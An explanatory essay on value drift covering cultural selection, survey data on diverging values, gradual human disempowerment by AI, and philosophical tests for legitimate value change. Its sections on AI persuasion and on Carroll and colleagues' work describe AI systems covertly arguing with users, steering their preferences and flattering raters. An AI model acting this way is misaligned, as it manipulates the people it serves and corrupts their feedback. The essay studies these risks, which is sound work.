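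Even if our culture is maladaptive, it may still be good. The interviewer suspects that Hanson's reasoning is circular, because we want to save parts of our culture from natural selection, and on Hanson's account this resistance to selection is killing our culture. Hanson answers that lineages with maladaptive habits disappear, so anyone who hopes to achieve something through their descendants has a reason to want adaptive habits. That is true, but people also achieve things through students, readers and other people's children, so a teacher with no children can still do a great deal to keep a value alive.

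### Does technology come first?

Garfinkel thinks drifting norms account for much less of long-run history. He guesses that the average human societies of 10,000 BC and AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much if technology and the economy had stayed the same. People began to farm before hierarchy and slavery became common, not because they had become less egalitarian or more willing to keep slaves. In his view, the available technology makes some kinds of society more likely to appear and last. For example, a ruler can tax stored grain more easily than wild berries, so farming makes it easier to support a king.

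One commenter on Garfinkel's post objects that vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in southern China for centuries, despite a similar climate and similar crops. This difference matters a great deal because factory farming may be one of the largest sources of human-caused suffering. Garfinkel accepts the objection and adds that Europe has been mostly Christian and the Middle East mostly Muslim for more than a thousand years. He claims that technology explains more as the period gets longer, not that it explains everything.

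His estimate is hard to check because nobody can rerun history without the plough. Fertility is a rough test, with mixed results. It has fallen as modern contraception and schooling have spread to societies with very different religions and politics, as he would expect. But Israeli Jews have the same technology as Europeans and many more children, so a culture can resist at least some of the pressure that technology creates.

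Garfinkel and Hanson may disagree less than they appear to. Garfinkel thinks technology shapes values partly because societies with unsuitable norms don't last, and he says random drift might become more important if selection weakened. Hanson thinks selection has already weakened. If he is right, Garfinkel's account could be true of the past 10,000 years but a poor guide to the next few centuries.

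### Four decades of survey answers

The World Values Survey has collected data on people's values in many countries since 1981. In 2024 Jackson and Medvedev published an analysis of its first four decades, covering 406,185 people in 76 countries and 40 questions that appeared in every round. For each question, they calculated the average answer in each country and checked whether these averages had moved closer together or further apart.

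They found that 27 of the 40 values had diverged. The spread between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of teaching children obedience. Most of the other changes were much smaller. On average, a country's distance from the world's typical answers rose by only 0.05 standard deviations for each standard deviation of time.

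Most of the largest changes happened in rich Western countries, which became more accepting of individual choice while average views in Asia and Africa stayed about the same. Some countries moved in opposite directions. The share of people who said obedience was an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

These results count against Hanson's claim that the world now has one dominant culture. In *World Value Drift*, he calls them mildly good news for variety. But he thinks the differences have little to do with fertility, that elites everywhere are probably closer to the Western trend, and that other people tend to follow elites eventually. He may be right about elites, but a survey of the general population includes too few of them to settle this. Values have also converged on a smaller scale, among neighbouring countries.

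The survey partly supports the view that economics drives values. Countries with similar incomes had similar values throughout the period, but getting richer did not have the same effect everywhere. In both Canada and Hong Kong, income per person was about $25,000 in 2000 and roughly doubled over the next twenty years. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, which widened the gap between them by half.

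In the West, change looks directional, at least on questions of personal freedom. We would expect one or two out of 40 unrelated values to move steadily by chance, because seven rounds of the survey allow only six changes, and six coin tosses all land the same way once in 32 tries. But the values that diverged most are closely related. Homosexuality, divorce, abortion, euthanasia, prostitution, suicide and children's obedience all concern how far individuals may decide for themselves. This suggests a common cause, though it could be temporary.

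The survey does not show that the trend is permanent. Pakistan's answers on obedience moved the other way, and the worldwide divergence slowed. In the 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the gap did not change significantly in the 2010s. Forty years is also too short to distinguish a lasting trend from a long swing. Kulveit and colleagues point out that societies have sometimes revoked rights or turned to mass murder within a few years.

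The survey also samples different people each time, so it doesn't measure how many individuals changed their minds. A country's average also changes when older people die and younger people with different views replace them. The German and Dutch surveys show that individuals do change, but not how much of the worldwide pattern this explains.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* starts by observing that large institutions serve people fairly well without being designed to. You can buy coffee because thousands of strangers earn a living by growing, shipping and roasting it, and you probably have the money to pay for it because you can do useful work. According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and workers have received about 60% of its income for more than a century. Governments have needed taxpayers,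 soldiers and officials, which gave even autocrats a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content.

Culture has depended on people too. Kulveit and colleagues compare ideas to organisms that live in human hosts. Some ideas, such as recipes, help their hosts, and others exploit them. But an ideology that destroyed its believers usually disappeared with them, which limited how harmful ideologies could become. This process is much the same as the competition between cultures that Hanson thinks has weakened.

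AI could weaken all of these connections at once. A firm that replaces its staff with AI can undercut one that doesn't, so its competitors have to do the same. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what citizens think. An ideology that AIs write, spread and act on could survive even if it ruins the people who hold it. Each change also makes the others harder to resist, since companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. All of this could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

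The result might look like prosperity for a long time. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer but have less and less influence over what the economy produces, much like Bostrom's eudaemonic agents. Kulveit and colleagues, who use the term, compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways livelier than ever but have little say in how the surrounding countries are run. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to pay for food, land and energy because machines could make more profitable use of the same resources.

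Most of this is a loss of influence rather than a drift in values, since people could go on wanting what they want now and stop getting it. Culture is different because it helps shape what people want. Many past societies would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. If AIs produced most of the stories, news and advice, people's wants could change to fit the new world, and their satisfaction would then be poor evidence that nothing had gone wrong. Kulveit and colleagues think we can still ask whether people are thriving, but someone has to decide what thriving means.

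*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots, suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs alone. If these teams do better work than people on their own but express human values less faithfully, important work could come to reflect those values less while humans still hold the jobs.

### Would people resist?

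In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) says that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse. In their account, a society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, but historically people have organised against changes they disliked, fought over new technologies and changed course. He borrows the idea that technology creates options and people decide whether to take them. He also thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the AI arrives.

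Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that people might try to use the state to protect their jobs, but that companies would be using their growing wealth to influence the state at the same time. So the disagreement is more about whether people's resistance would remain strong as they lost influence than about whether they would resist.

In a simple model with invented rates, how much influence people keep depends on whether losing influence also weakens their resistance. Suppose that each year AI removes 3% of the influence people still have, and resistance restores 2% of what they have lost. Their influence will settle at 40% of its original level, because 3% of 40 equals 2% of 60. Now suppose that resistance starts out equally strong, but people with half as much influence can push back only half as hard. Resistance will then always restore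 less than AI removes, and human influence will fall towards zero.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that politics offers hope because humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), however, suggests that people could keep the vote but still lose power. It describes officials who come to treat human deliberation as a slow, expensive obstacle and hand more decisions to AI. People then get out of practice at making those decisions and eventually can't challenge the AI's decisions.

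Laws could also protect people by penalizing stronger parties that mistreat them, but only if someone enforces those laws. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that if the enforcer is another AI, this protection depends on whether that AI cares about people. If humans keep control of the AIs, everyone else's protection depends on whether those humans care about them. The paper's model also suggests that the people in control would be safe for much longer than the rest of the population, so they might see little reason for alarm.

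None of this shows that a loss of influence would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people can depend on AI without losing power to it, and that disempowerment is permanent only if they have no realistic way to recover their influence. People depend on electricity companies today but can still regulate them. It is harder to say whether they could regulate an AI system that also ran the courts, the newspapers and the police.

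### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

AI might also change people's values by talking to them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 assigned conversations with 6,923 people. The AI was reliably more persuasive, even when the experts had chosen the topic, done research and practised for hours. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Its main advantage was the amount of information it could supply. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it.

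Covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use seems to change people's opinions much less than a single openly persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

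The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly finds no evidence that AI's success at persuading people in studies has carried over outside them. This is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot could quietly change someone's politics in a couple of months.

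It is much weaker evidence about deep values. An opinion on an economic policy is largely a belief about means, so even the 21-point shift might involve no change in values. An experiment that moved opinions very little also doesn't show that values would be equally hard to move by other means. A chatbot might change someone's values more by becoming their closest companion than by arguing about economics.

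Eight weeks is also short compared with the decades over which societies change. If every eight weeks of covert argument added another 0.034 standard deviations, opinion would move by about 2.2 standard deviations in ten years, a very large shift. But persuasion usually fades. In earlier experiments with political chatbots, about half the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). If the effect of covert persuasion faded as quickly as the effect in Britain, the total would never exceed about 0.05 standard deviations, however long the persuasion continued. The experiment is too short to show which estimate is closer to the truth.

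The experiment also changed only one source of opinion. Participants' friends, families and newspapers stayed the same, whereas in the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, most of those sources would change together. And the participants had presumably grown up without chatbots, but much of the change in a society's values may come from children who never held the old values.

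## How to tell a change of mind from a loss of values

Polls and experiments can show that people have come to want different things, but not whether they have lost anything. To find out, you could ask whether someone approved of the change beforehand, whether they approve of it now, whether they changed for good reasons, or whether they could change back. Each test gives a strange answer in some cases, and the tests often conflict when the change is slow.

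### New beliefs and new values

A donor who stops giving because she thinks the food never arrived has changed a belief, not a value. Strohmaier and Messerli (2024), in *Preference Change*, would say she has lost a derived preference, not a fundamental one.

You can often tell the two apart by correcting the belief. A donor who stopped giving because she thought the food hadn't arrived should start again if she learns that it did. If she doesn't, she has probably stopped caring about hungry people, or never cared much. Engineers could test an emulation this way by copying it, giving the copy the corrected information and seeing what it did.

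The check fails when information changes someone's values directly. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an outgoing person who gets a letter about the death of someone they love, and afterwards no longer wants company. The letter changed what the person wanted without giving them any reason to think that parties are less fun. If they later learned that the letter was a mistake, they might not change back.

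Theorists can also explain away almost any change in values. In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that even heroin addiction need not involve a change in values. They claimed that addicts want euphoria as much as they always did, but using heroin makes euphoria harder to produce, so they need more of the drug. Similarly, you could say that an emulation that has dropped all its friends always wanted satisfaction and has found an easier way to get it.

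### A hundred small cuts

In the hardest cases, someone's values change although they have made no mistake about the facts. Suppose an emulation has five hours of leisure a day. Its employer offers it a small pay rise for cutting its leisure by 2%, or six minutes. It agrees, gets used to the shorter breaks, and comes to care slightly less about leisure. The employer repeats the offer until it has made it a hundred times in all. At every stage, the emulation would accept any future in which it keeps at least 90% of its current leisure.

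| Cuts so far | Leisure per day | Share of the original | Would the first self have accepted this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 h 00 min | 100% | Yes |
| 1 | 4 h 54 min | 98% | Yes |
| 5 | 4 h 31 min | 90.4% | Yes |
| 6 | 4 h 26 min | 88.6% | No |
| 50 | 1 h 49 min | 36.4% | No |
| 100 | 40 min | 13.3% | No |

After 100 cuts of 2% each, the emulation has about 13% of the leisure it started with (0.98^100). The original version would have stopped after five cuts, but by then a slightly different version was deciding.

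Scott Alexander tells a similar story in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Gandhi would never take a pill that turned him into a murderer, even for a million dollars. But he might accept a million dollars to take a pill that made him 1% less reluctant to kill, since he would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity. If someone keeps repeating the offer, and each new Gandhi is willing to become up to 5% more murderous, he will keep taking pills until he is a murderer. He could swear at the start to stop at five pills, but after taking five he would want to break the oath.

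Both stories depend on approval not being transitive. A may approve of becoming B, and B of becoming C, even though A would be horrified by C. So a chain of approvals doesn't show that anyone at the beginning would have approved of the end.

In her mid-1980s essay *Opting*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes two ways people make decisions that change who they are. Someone who opts knows that the choice is momentous and irreversible, as Edward VIII presumably did when he gave up the throne to marry. Someone who drifts knowingly makes decisions but doesn't realise that any of them is big. She quotes the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who observed that people can end up locked into a career or a marriage without ever definitely deciding on it. They also reported a study in which many lawbreakers had slipped into a life of crime in the same way.

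The emulation is drifting if it never adds up the cuts. If it had added them up at the start, it would have had to either refuse them or knowingly accept 40 minutes a day. Adding them up later helps less, because after fifty cuts the emulation would be comparing 40 minutes with the 1 hour 49 minutes it had left, and it would already care less about the difference.

Ullmann-Margalit thinks it is reasonable to break a momentous decision into smaller, reversible ones, such as living with someone before marrying them, or teaching abroad for a term before accepting a permanent job there. These trials work because people learn what the new life is like before it has changed them very much. The emulation's standards, however, change faster than its knowledge grows, because it already knows what six fewer minutes of leisure are like and so learns almost nothing from each cut.

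### Approval before and after

The emulation approves of each of the hundred cuts just before making it, so the cuts pass the test of prior approval when judged one at a time. But its first self would have refused the whole series if asked, and asking that self about the series seems the better way to tell whether the emulation's values survived.

However, people sometimes refuse changes that would be good for them. Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) describes a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having theirs. He finally had a child, became boring as he had feared, and was happy. His earlier self didn't want the preferences that his later self has and approves of. She leaves open whether he chose rightly, because it is unclear which self should judge. But if a change of mind required prior approval, we would have to count his change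 as a loss of values even though he is content with it, which seems too harsh.

He may also have been in a poor position to judge. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that people may have no satisfactory reasons for choices like this, at least on the usual assumptions about rational choice. Ullmann-Margalit noticed the problem earlier, according to Oxford University Press (2021). Part of Paul's argument is that you can't know what it is like to be a parent until you are one. An emulation deciding whether to give up sleep or merge with a friend would have the same problem.

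If we ask for approval afterwards instead, the last self approves all hundred cuts, because it is content with its 40 minutes. But people can be content for bad reasons. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster calls this an adaptive preference, a desire that has shrunk to fit what is available. He uses it to object to the view that a good society is one that satisfies people's desires. On that view, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since he no longer wants them. An employer could use the same argument to defend abolishing leisure if workers had stopped missing it.

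Elster contrasts the fox with people such as Buddhists and Stoics, who deliberately train themselves to want less and know why they are doing it. The fox doesn't notice his desires changing, and he might not be able to keep believing the grapes are sour if he understood where that belief came from.

*Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999), a critique of Elster, denies any basic conflict between adjusting your desires to what is possible and being rational or autonomous. This seems right in many ordinary cases. A runner who loses a leg and gradually comes to prefer chess hasn't deceived herself, even if she never planned the change. You could test whether a preference is only an adaptation by making the lost option available again. If you offered the last self its five hours back at full pay and it gladly accepted, its preference was only an adaptation. If it refused, its values have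 probably changed more deeply, but we still wouldn't know whether the change was a loss.

You could also require approval both before and after the change. This would rule out the cases of the fox and the hundred cuts, but also those of the happy father and any slave owner who would have resisted a change of heart he was later glad of.

### AI systems that change the people they serve

Engineers face a practical version of this problem, because an AI system that tries to give people what they want can also change what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that the usual methods for training such systems treated people's preferences as fixed. They worked out what could happen when preferences change.

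In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. Let r(θ, a) be the score Bob gives the system's action a when his mind is in state θ. Bob currently gives −100 to being shown conspiracy theories, but would give it +100 as a conspiracy theorist. Suppose the system shows him conspiracy theories for ten rounds, and that doing nothing would have scored 0.

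| Whose opinion counts | What the system adds up | Total over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | r(θ at start, a) | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is in each round | r(θ in that round, a) | +800 |
| Bob at the end | r(θ at end, a) | +1,000 |

A system that tries to please Bob from moment to moment will accept one bad round to get nine good ones. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time work roughly like this. They compare the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them, to pleasing Bob at the end. This training may help explain why chatbots flatter people, since flattery can win over the person giving the rating.

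Serving Bob's original preferences would avoid this, but if he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned them, it would keep him one and draw him back if he began to have doubts. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. A system that served this ambition would push him to write poetry and keep encouraging him after he came to hate it.

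Making the system optimize only for the next click doesn't reliably help either. It can't then plan to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist over several rounds, but it will still show him clickbait, which gets a click now and makes him distrust its recommendations later. Optimizing over a longer period would discourage clickbait, because Bob's lost trust would lower the system's score.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for whose preferences should count, and find faults in all of them. For example, a system could go by the preferences people would have developed without it, but then it couldn't help them develop better ones. Or it could pick one set of preferences as correct, as Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition does, but someone has to justify the choice. Their most cautious rule lets the system act only if every self the person could become would consider the result at least as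 good as if the system had done nothing, which in Bob's case rules out every action.

In the emulation's case, this rule would allow at most five cuts, because the first self would object to the sixth. That result is attractive, but it comes from giving every possible self a veto. A convinced slave owner's present self could use its veto to prevent anyone from changing his mind.

The paper also shows why no rule of this kind can be enough. Suppose the system nags Bob to exercise instead. He hates the idea now, but once he starts he will love it and be glad the system insisted. The numbers and the pattern of approval are the same as in the original example, but most people would think the system had done him a favour.

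These are theoretical results about what training rewards, and they don't show how much real systems change people. In the 2026 experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, eight weeks of covert argument from a chatbot hardly moved people's opinions. But the researchers chose the chatbot's target in advance. A system that could choose which preferences to influence might look for the ones easiest to change.

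### Reasons, pressure and selection

An obvious difference between exercise and conspiracy theories is that exercise is good for Bob. But people who disagree about values may also disagree about which outcomes are better, so a more neutral approach is to look at how the change came about.

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann judges whether a change in values is legitimate by the process that caused it, not by the result. She illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he listens carefully for several weeks until he hears what a friend hears in it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches whatever a recommendation algorithm suggests and becomes obsessed. Most people would object to how Elsa came to love jazz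 but not to how Daniel did. Finley's case is less clear, because nobody forced Finley to watch, but the algorithm may have exploited habits that Finley couldn't easily control.

Ammann thinks the main difference is how far each person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. She argues that AI systems should avoid causing illegitimate changes in people's values or preventing legitimate ones.

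Daniel is an example of what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration. In her account, an aspirant has a partial, indirect sense of why something is valuable, and acts on it in the hope of understanding more. This is how she explains why someone who doesn't yet love jazz can have a reason to try, even though they can't fully see why it is worth loving. She considers aspiration a rational way to change.

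By this standard, the emulation's hundred cuts look like a loss of values. It wanted the pay rises, and its declining interest in leisure was a side effect it never sought. But an aspirant could make the same cuts. A mathematician, for example, might suspect that her subject deserves far more of her life than she gives it, and trade away a few minutes of leisure at a time to find out. The table of her leisure would look the same as the emulation's, but we would have much less reason to say that she had lost anything.

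A good process can still lead to terrible values. A young man might suspect that there is something noble in a violent political movement, spend months patiently reading its literature, and come to love it. He directed every step and could have stopped at any time. On the other hand, many changes that people welcome don't come from reasoning. Falling in love, one of the examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, tends to change which people and activities someone prefers, but hardly anyone falls in love after weighing the arguments. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that when Tolstoy went to live as a peasant, he was a convert who felt that he had no alternative. It would be odd to conclude from this alone that he had lost his values. Antidepressants also act on the brain without using arguments, and they can restore someone's interest in things they used to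 care about.

Copying makes it even harder to tell whether reasons were responsible for a change of mind. Suppose an argument for giving up leisure persuades one copy of an emulation in ten. The employer runs a thousand copies, keeps the hundred that agree, and deletes the rest. It then repeats the process on the remaining copies with two more arguments that are just as weak. On average, one copy will be left. It will sincerely hold three new opinions and be able to give its reasons for each, even though each argument failed to persuade 90% of the copies that considered it. If the employer makes a new workforce from that copy, every member will remember changing its mind after careful thought.

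Each memory is accurate, but the workforce holds these opinions because the employer deleted everyone who disagreed, rather than because of the arguments. To judge whether a population of emulations has learned something, you would therefore need to ask the survivors for their reasons and also find out how many copies heard the same reasons and weren't convinced.

### Whether the change could be undone

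Reversibility seems worth looking for because it lets people recover from mistakes, but many good changes are permanent. You can't forget how to read, and a happy father can't go back to never having had a child. Ullmann-Margalit treats irrevocability as part of what makes a decision a case of opting, and gives the example of people who defected from communist countries to the West. If irreversible changes were always losses, nobody could gain from such a decision.

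In a world of emulations, nearly every change would be technically reversible, because someone could store a copy of the first self and restart it. But the last self wouldn't want to reverse the changes. Undoing only the latest cut would give it back 49 seconds a day, and it would see undoing all of them as replacing a sensible worker with a lazy one. The self who would want to reverse them exists only as a file, like the saved copy of Parfit's young Russian.

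Waking a saved copy of the original self from time to time and letting it decide would again make changes depend on the earlier self's approval. A saved copy of a slave owner, for example, could cancel two centuries of moral change.

The saved copy of the first self might be more useful as a source of evidence than as the one who decides. It could spend a few weeks with the last self, see how the last self lives, hear its reasons and give an opinion. If the first self came to agree, that would be some evidence that the last self had learned something. If the first self understood everything and was still appalled, that would be evidence of a loss, at least by the first self's own considered values. The visit would have to be short, because after a few years in the same surroundings, with the same employer making the same offers, the first self would probably have drifted too.

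### Finding yourself and losing yourself

When these tests disagree, intuition may be a poor guide. People who say that someone has "found himself" or "isn't himself any more" are judging which of his values are really his. Three studies by Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) suggest that such judgements partly reflect whether people like the change.

In one study, people were more likely to see a stranger's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. In a second study, these judgements depended on the observer's own values. Liberals saw more of the true self in changes towards liberal values, and conservatives in changes towards conservative ones. In similar experiments, participants considered a man who is attracted to other men but believes homosexuality is wrong. Liberals tended to think the attraction came from his true self, while conservatives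 were more likely to think the belief did.

In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman repeated the first two studies with 803 Americans and found the same pattern. The table gives each effect's size as partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that the effect explains after setting aside the study's other effects.

| What the researchers tested | Original | Replication |
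|---|---|---|
| Good or bad change, choosing between answers | 39% | 20% |
| Good or bad change, rating on a scale | 33% | 22% |
| Match between the change and the observer's politics | 4% | 35% |

In the replication, the effect of moral approval is smaller but still large. The effect of politics is much larger, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Lee and Feldman used a different rating scale and let people say they were neither liberal nor conservative.

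People also seem to think that bad changes go deeper than good ones. Heiphetz (2018) describes a study by Kevin Tobia in which adults thought that a fictional character's identity would change more if the character changed for the worse than for the better. The tendency to see the true self as good may not be limited to Americans. Strohminger acknowledges in *Nina Strohminger’s response* that critics were concerned about whether it would hold elsewhere, but according to Lee and Feldman, a later cross-cultural study found it consistently.

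The experiments don't show that people ignore how a change came about. The participants read short descriptions of someone unlike them in almost every way, so they had little else to go on. If they had learned that a cult had drugged the stranger, many might have answered differently. But our knowledge of future minds is mostly about as limited as those descriptions, so our intuitions about such minds are likely to have the same bias.

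If the emulation with 40 minutes of leisure seems to have lost itself, that may be mostly because you like leisure. Someone who admires hard work might feel that it had found its vocation. You can check by keeping the process the same and reversing the direction. Suppose an emulation that lives for its work starts with 40 minutes of leisure a day and increases it by 2% at each of 100 steps, ending with about 4 hours 50 minutes. Each self approves of the next step, but the first self would have been disgusted by the result. If you consider this a recovery but consider the hundred cuts a loss, you object to the result rather than the process.

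People can reasonably object to the result, as those who judge the future by a fixed standard openly do. But they can't then use the process to persuade someone who prefers work to leisure, because the process was the same in both cases.

Even if values have changed at random, history can look like progress to those who look back on it, and this bias would strengthen that impression. Emulations that approved of their own values might sincerely report that their ancestors, with their five hours of leisure, hadn't yet become their true selves.

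## Could value drift be stopped, and at what cost?

Even if people agreed on which changes in values were losses, they would still need a way to prevent those changes. The proposed remedies range from checking copies for errors to putting a single authority in charge of the world. Bostrom thinks the smaller remedies would fail without such an authority.

### Exact copies and trusted overseers

The simplest remedy is to copy minds exactly. Bostrom suggests checking several times that a copy matches its original before anyone runs it. Hardware faults can also corrupt a mind in storage, but a computer can correct them by storing several copies of each digit and using the majority value. If each copy of a digit has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong at any check, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in a million with three copies and about once in eight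 trillion with nine.

This protects a mind in storage but not one that is running, learning and upgrading itself. For upgrades, Bostrom suggests "safety pacts", in which you give someone you trust the power to reverse an upgrade if they believe it has changed you in a way you wouldn't have approved of beforehand. An emulation could give this power to a copy of itself, which would stay as it was and watch over the change for a set period. Parfit's young Russian arranged something similar with his wife, but she could only keep the land from him, not restore his ideals.

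Safety pacts would work better against sudden changes than slow ones. If an emulation accepts a hundred small cuts in its leisure, an overseer who compares each version with the one before will find little to object to. If the power to reverse a change expires after a month, an overseer who eventually notices the trend can undo only the latest cuts. Comparing every version with the original would stop the cuts in time, but the same rule would also reverse a slave owner's change of heart. Bostrom mentions the idea only in a footnote, as something worth exploring.

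### Why prevention would not be enough

Bostrom sees only two ways to avoid the futures he fears. People could prevent the agents that would outcompete eudaemonic ones from arising, or they could change the conditions of competition so that eudaemonic agents do well. He thinks prevention alone can't work.

Preventing copying errors would not be enough to stop value drift, because new kinds of agent can arise in other ways. People might combine mental modules in ways that have unexpected effects, install new abilities that change what they want, grow up, or come across a new idea. To rule all this out, a society would have to ban enhancement, personal experiments and social reform, and Bostrom thinks such a fossilised world would be bad in itself. Even without these changes, some people alive today would happily give up leisure to have more copies, and he sees no way to remove them from the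 population that is both practical and ethical.

Near-perfect prevention would mostly delay value drift. Suppose one agent in a billion escapes prevention, and its descendants grow 1 percentage point faster per period than everyone else. They will make up half the population after about 2,070 periods. If only one in ten billion escaped, it would take about 2,300 periods. Making prevention ten times better therefore adds only 230 periods, which is less than eight months if each period is a day. To do better, someone would have to keep finding the fast-growing lineages and stop them from multiplying.

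Bostrom still thinks prevention could help in particular cases. For example, a law might forbid people to build powerful AIs that are hostile to human values, because the harm is clear and the ban would have relatively minor drawbacks.

### Taxing work and paying for play

The alternative is to change what competition rewards. Laws and customs already help determine which ways of life succeed, so Bostrom doesn't regard this as propping up the weak. A government could ban the outsourcing of mental work, but many tasks may be done most efficiently that way. He would rather tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that people outsource only where it is most useful. He also sees no need to get rid of every other kind of agent, because many would be harmless or helpful, as other species are to us.

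The earlier example of two growth rates shows roughly what this would cost. Eudaemonic agents' wealth grows at 5% per period because they spend 1 percentage point on play and art, while their rivals' wealth grows at 6%. Suppose a government taxes the rivals' wealth each period and gives the money to the eudaemonic agents, who invest it. If eudaemonic agents hold a share x of all wealth, a tax of x percentage points keeps that share constant. Both groups' wealth then grows at (6 − x)%.

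| Eudaemonic share to maintain | Tax on rivals' wealth per period | Growth of the whole society | Periods until an untaxed society of equal size is ten times as rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 5.9% | 2,303 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 5.5% | 461 |
| 90% | 0.9% | 5.1% | 256 |

The taxes are low, and everyone keeps getting richer. As long as no other society is competing with this one, the policy looks cheap.

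Eudaemonic agents might need a subsidy, even though people who value music already pay for it without a tax on investment to encourage concerts. Bostrom gives three reasons why a free market might not protect what people value. One is that property rights may be insecure, because powerful rivals could steal. Another is that nobody yet owns most of space, so even perfect courts on Earth wouldn't stop the fastest-growing groups from claiming it.

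Agents may also lose their values gradually. If one in a thousand eudaemonic agents loses its taste for play each period and no agent acquires it, half will have lost it after 693 periods, no matter how secure their property is.

Finally, the survival of eudaemonic agents may be a public good, meaning that everyone who cares about it benefits whether or not they pay. Suppose a million people want such agents to exist in the distant future, and every dollar in a conservation fund is worth a hundredth of a cent to each of them. A dollar then does $100 worth of good, but the person who gives it benefits by only a hundredth of a cent. If everyone considers only their own benefit, nobody gives, although they would all be better off if everyone did. Some people do give to causes like this, so the market would probably provide some protection, but less than people want.

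### Why Bostrom wants a singleton

A country could solve the public goods problem by taxing its own citizens, but it would then have to compete with countries that didn't. In the last column of the table, a society that keeps half its wealth with eudaemonic agents grows half a percentage point more slowly than an untaxed one, and after 461 periods the untaxed society is ten times as rich. Bostrom expects the eudaemonic countries to be marginalised, to die out or to give up their policies. Emulations could reach that point quickly because they multiply so fast. A country could avoid this outcome if protecting play also made its economy as productive as possible.

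He concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, since it would have no outside competitors. It could be a democratic world state, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of great powers, or a moral code so widely shared that people enforced it themselves. To keep control across interstellar distances, it could send out only colonists who deeply wanted to obey its basic laws and to create descendants who did too. It could delay colonization until it was able to create such colonists.

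Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than current politics suggests, because human cooperation has tended to widen over history and better surveillance or lie detection could make agreements easier to enforce. But the historical trend is weak evidence that the whole world will unite, because countries have often united against a common enemy, and a world state would have none.

Wei Dai also thought that only a singleton could prevent value drift, as he told Christiano in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*. Dai doubted that humanity would act in time. By the time it did, values might have drifted a long way, or colonists might have scattered too far for anyone to govern. Christiano replied that a singleton would help with any risky technology but need not be the only solution. A world authority that could slow progress would also have made early explosives safer, but few people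 conclude that explosives required one.

Dai's main worry was that careful people would fall behind while they made each new AI safe, and that even secure property on Earth wouldn't stop their share of the wider universe from shrinking. A commenter on Christiano's post *Why might the future be good* worries that the kind of agent that reliably keeps its values may be too inefficient to survive competition, even if it could survive as a singleton. People could keep up without a singleton if they found a way to pass on their values that took hardly any extra time or money. It would have to take very little of either, because small handicaps compound.

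### Could anyone fix values permanently?

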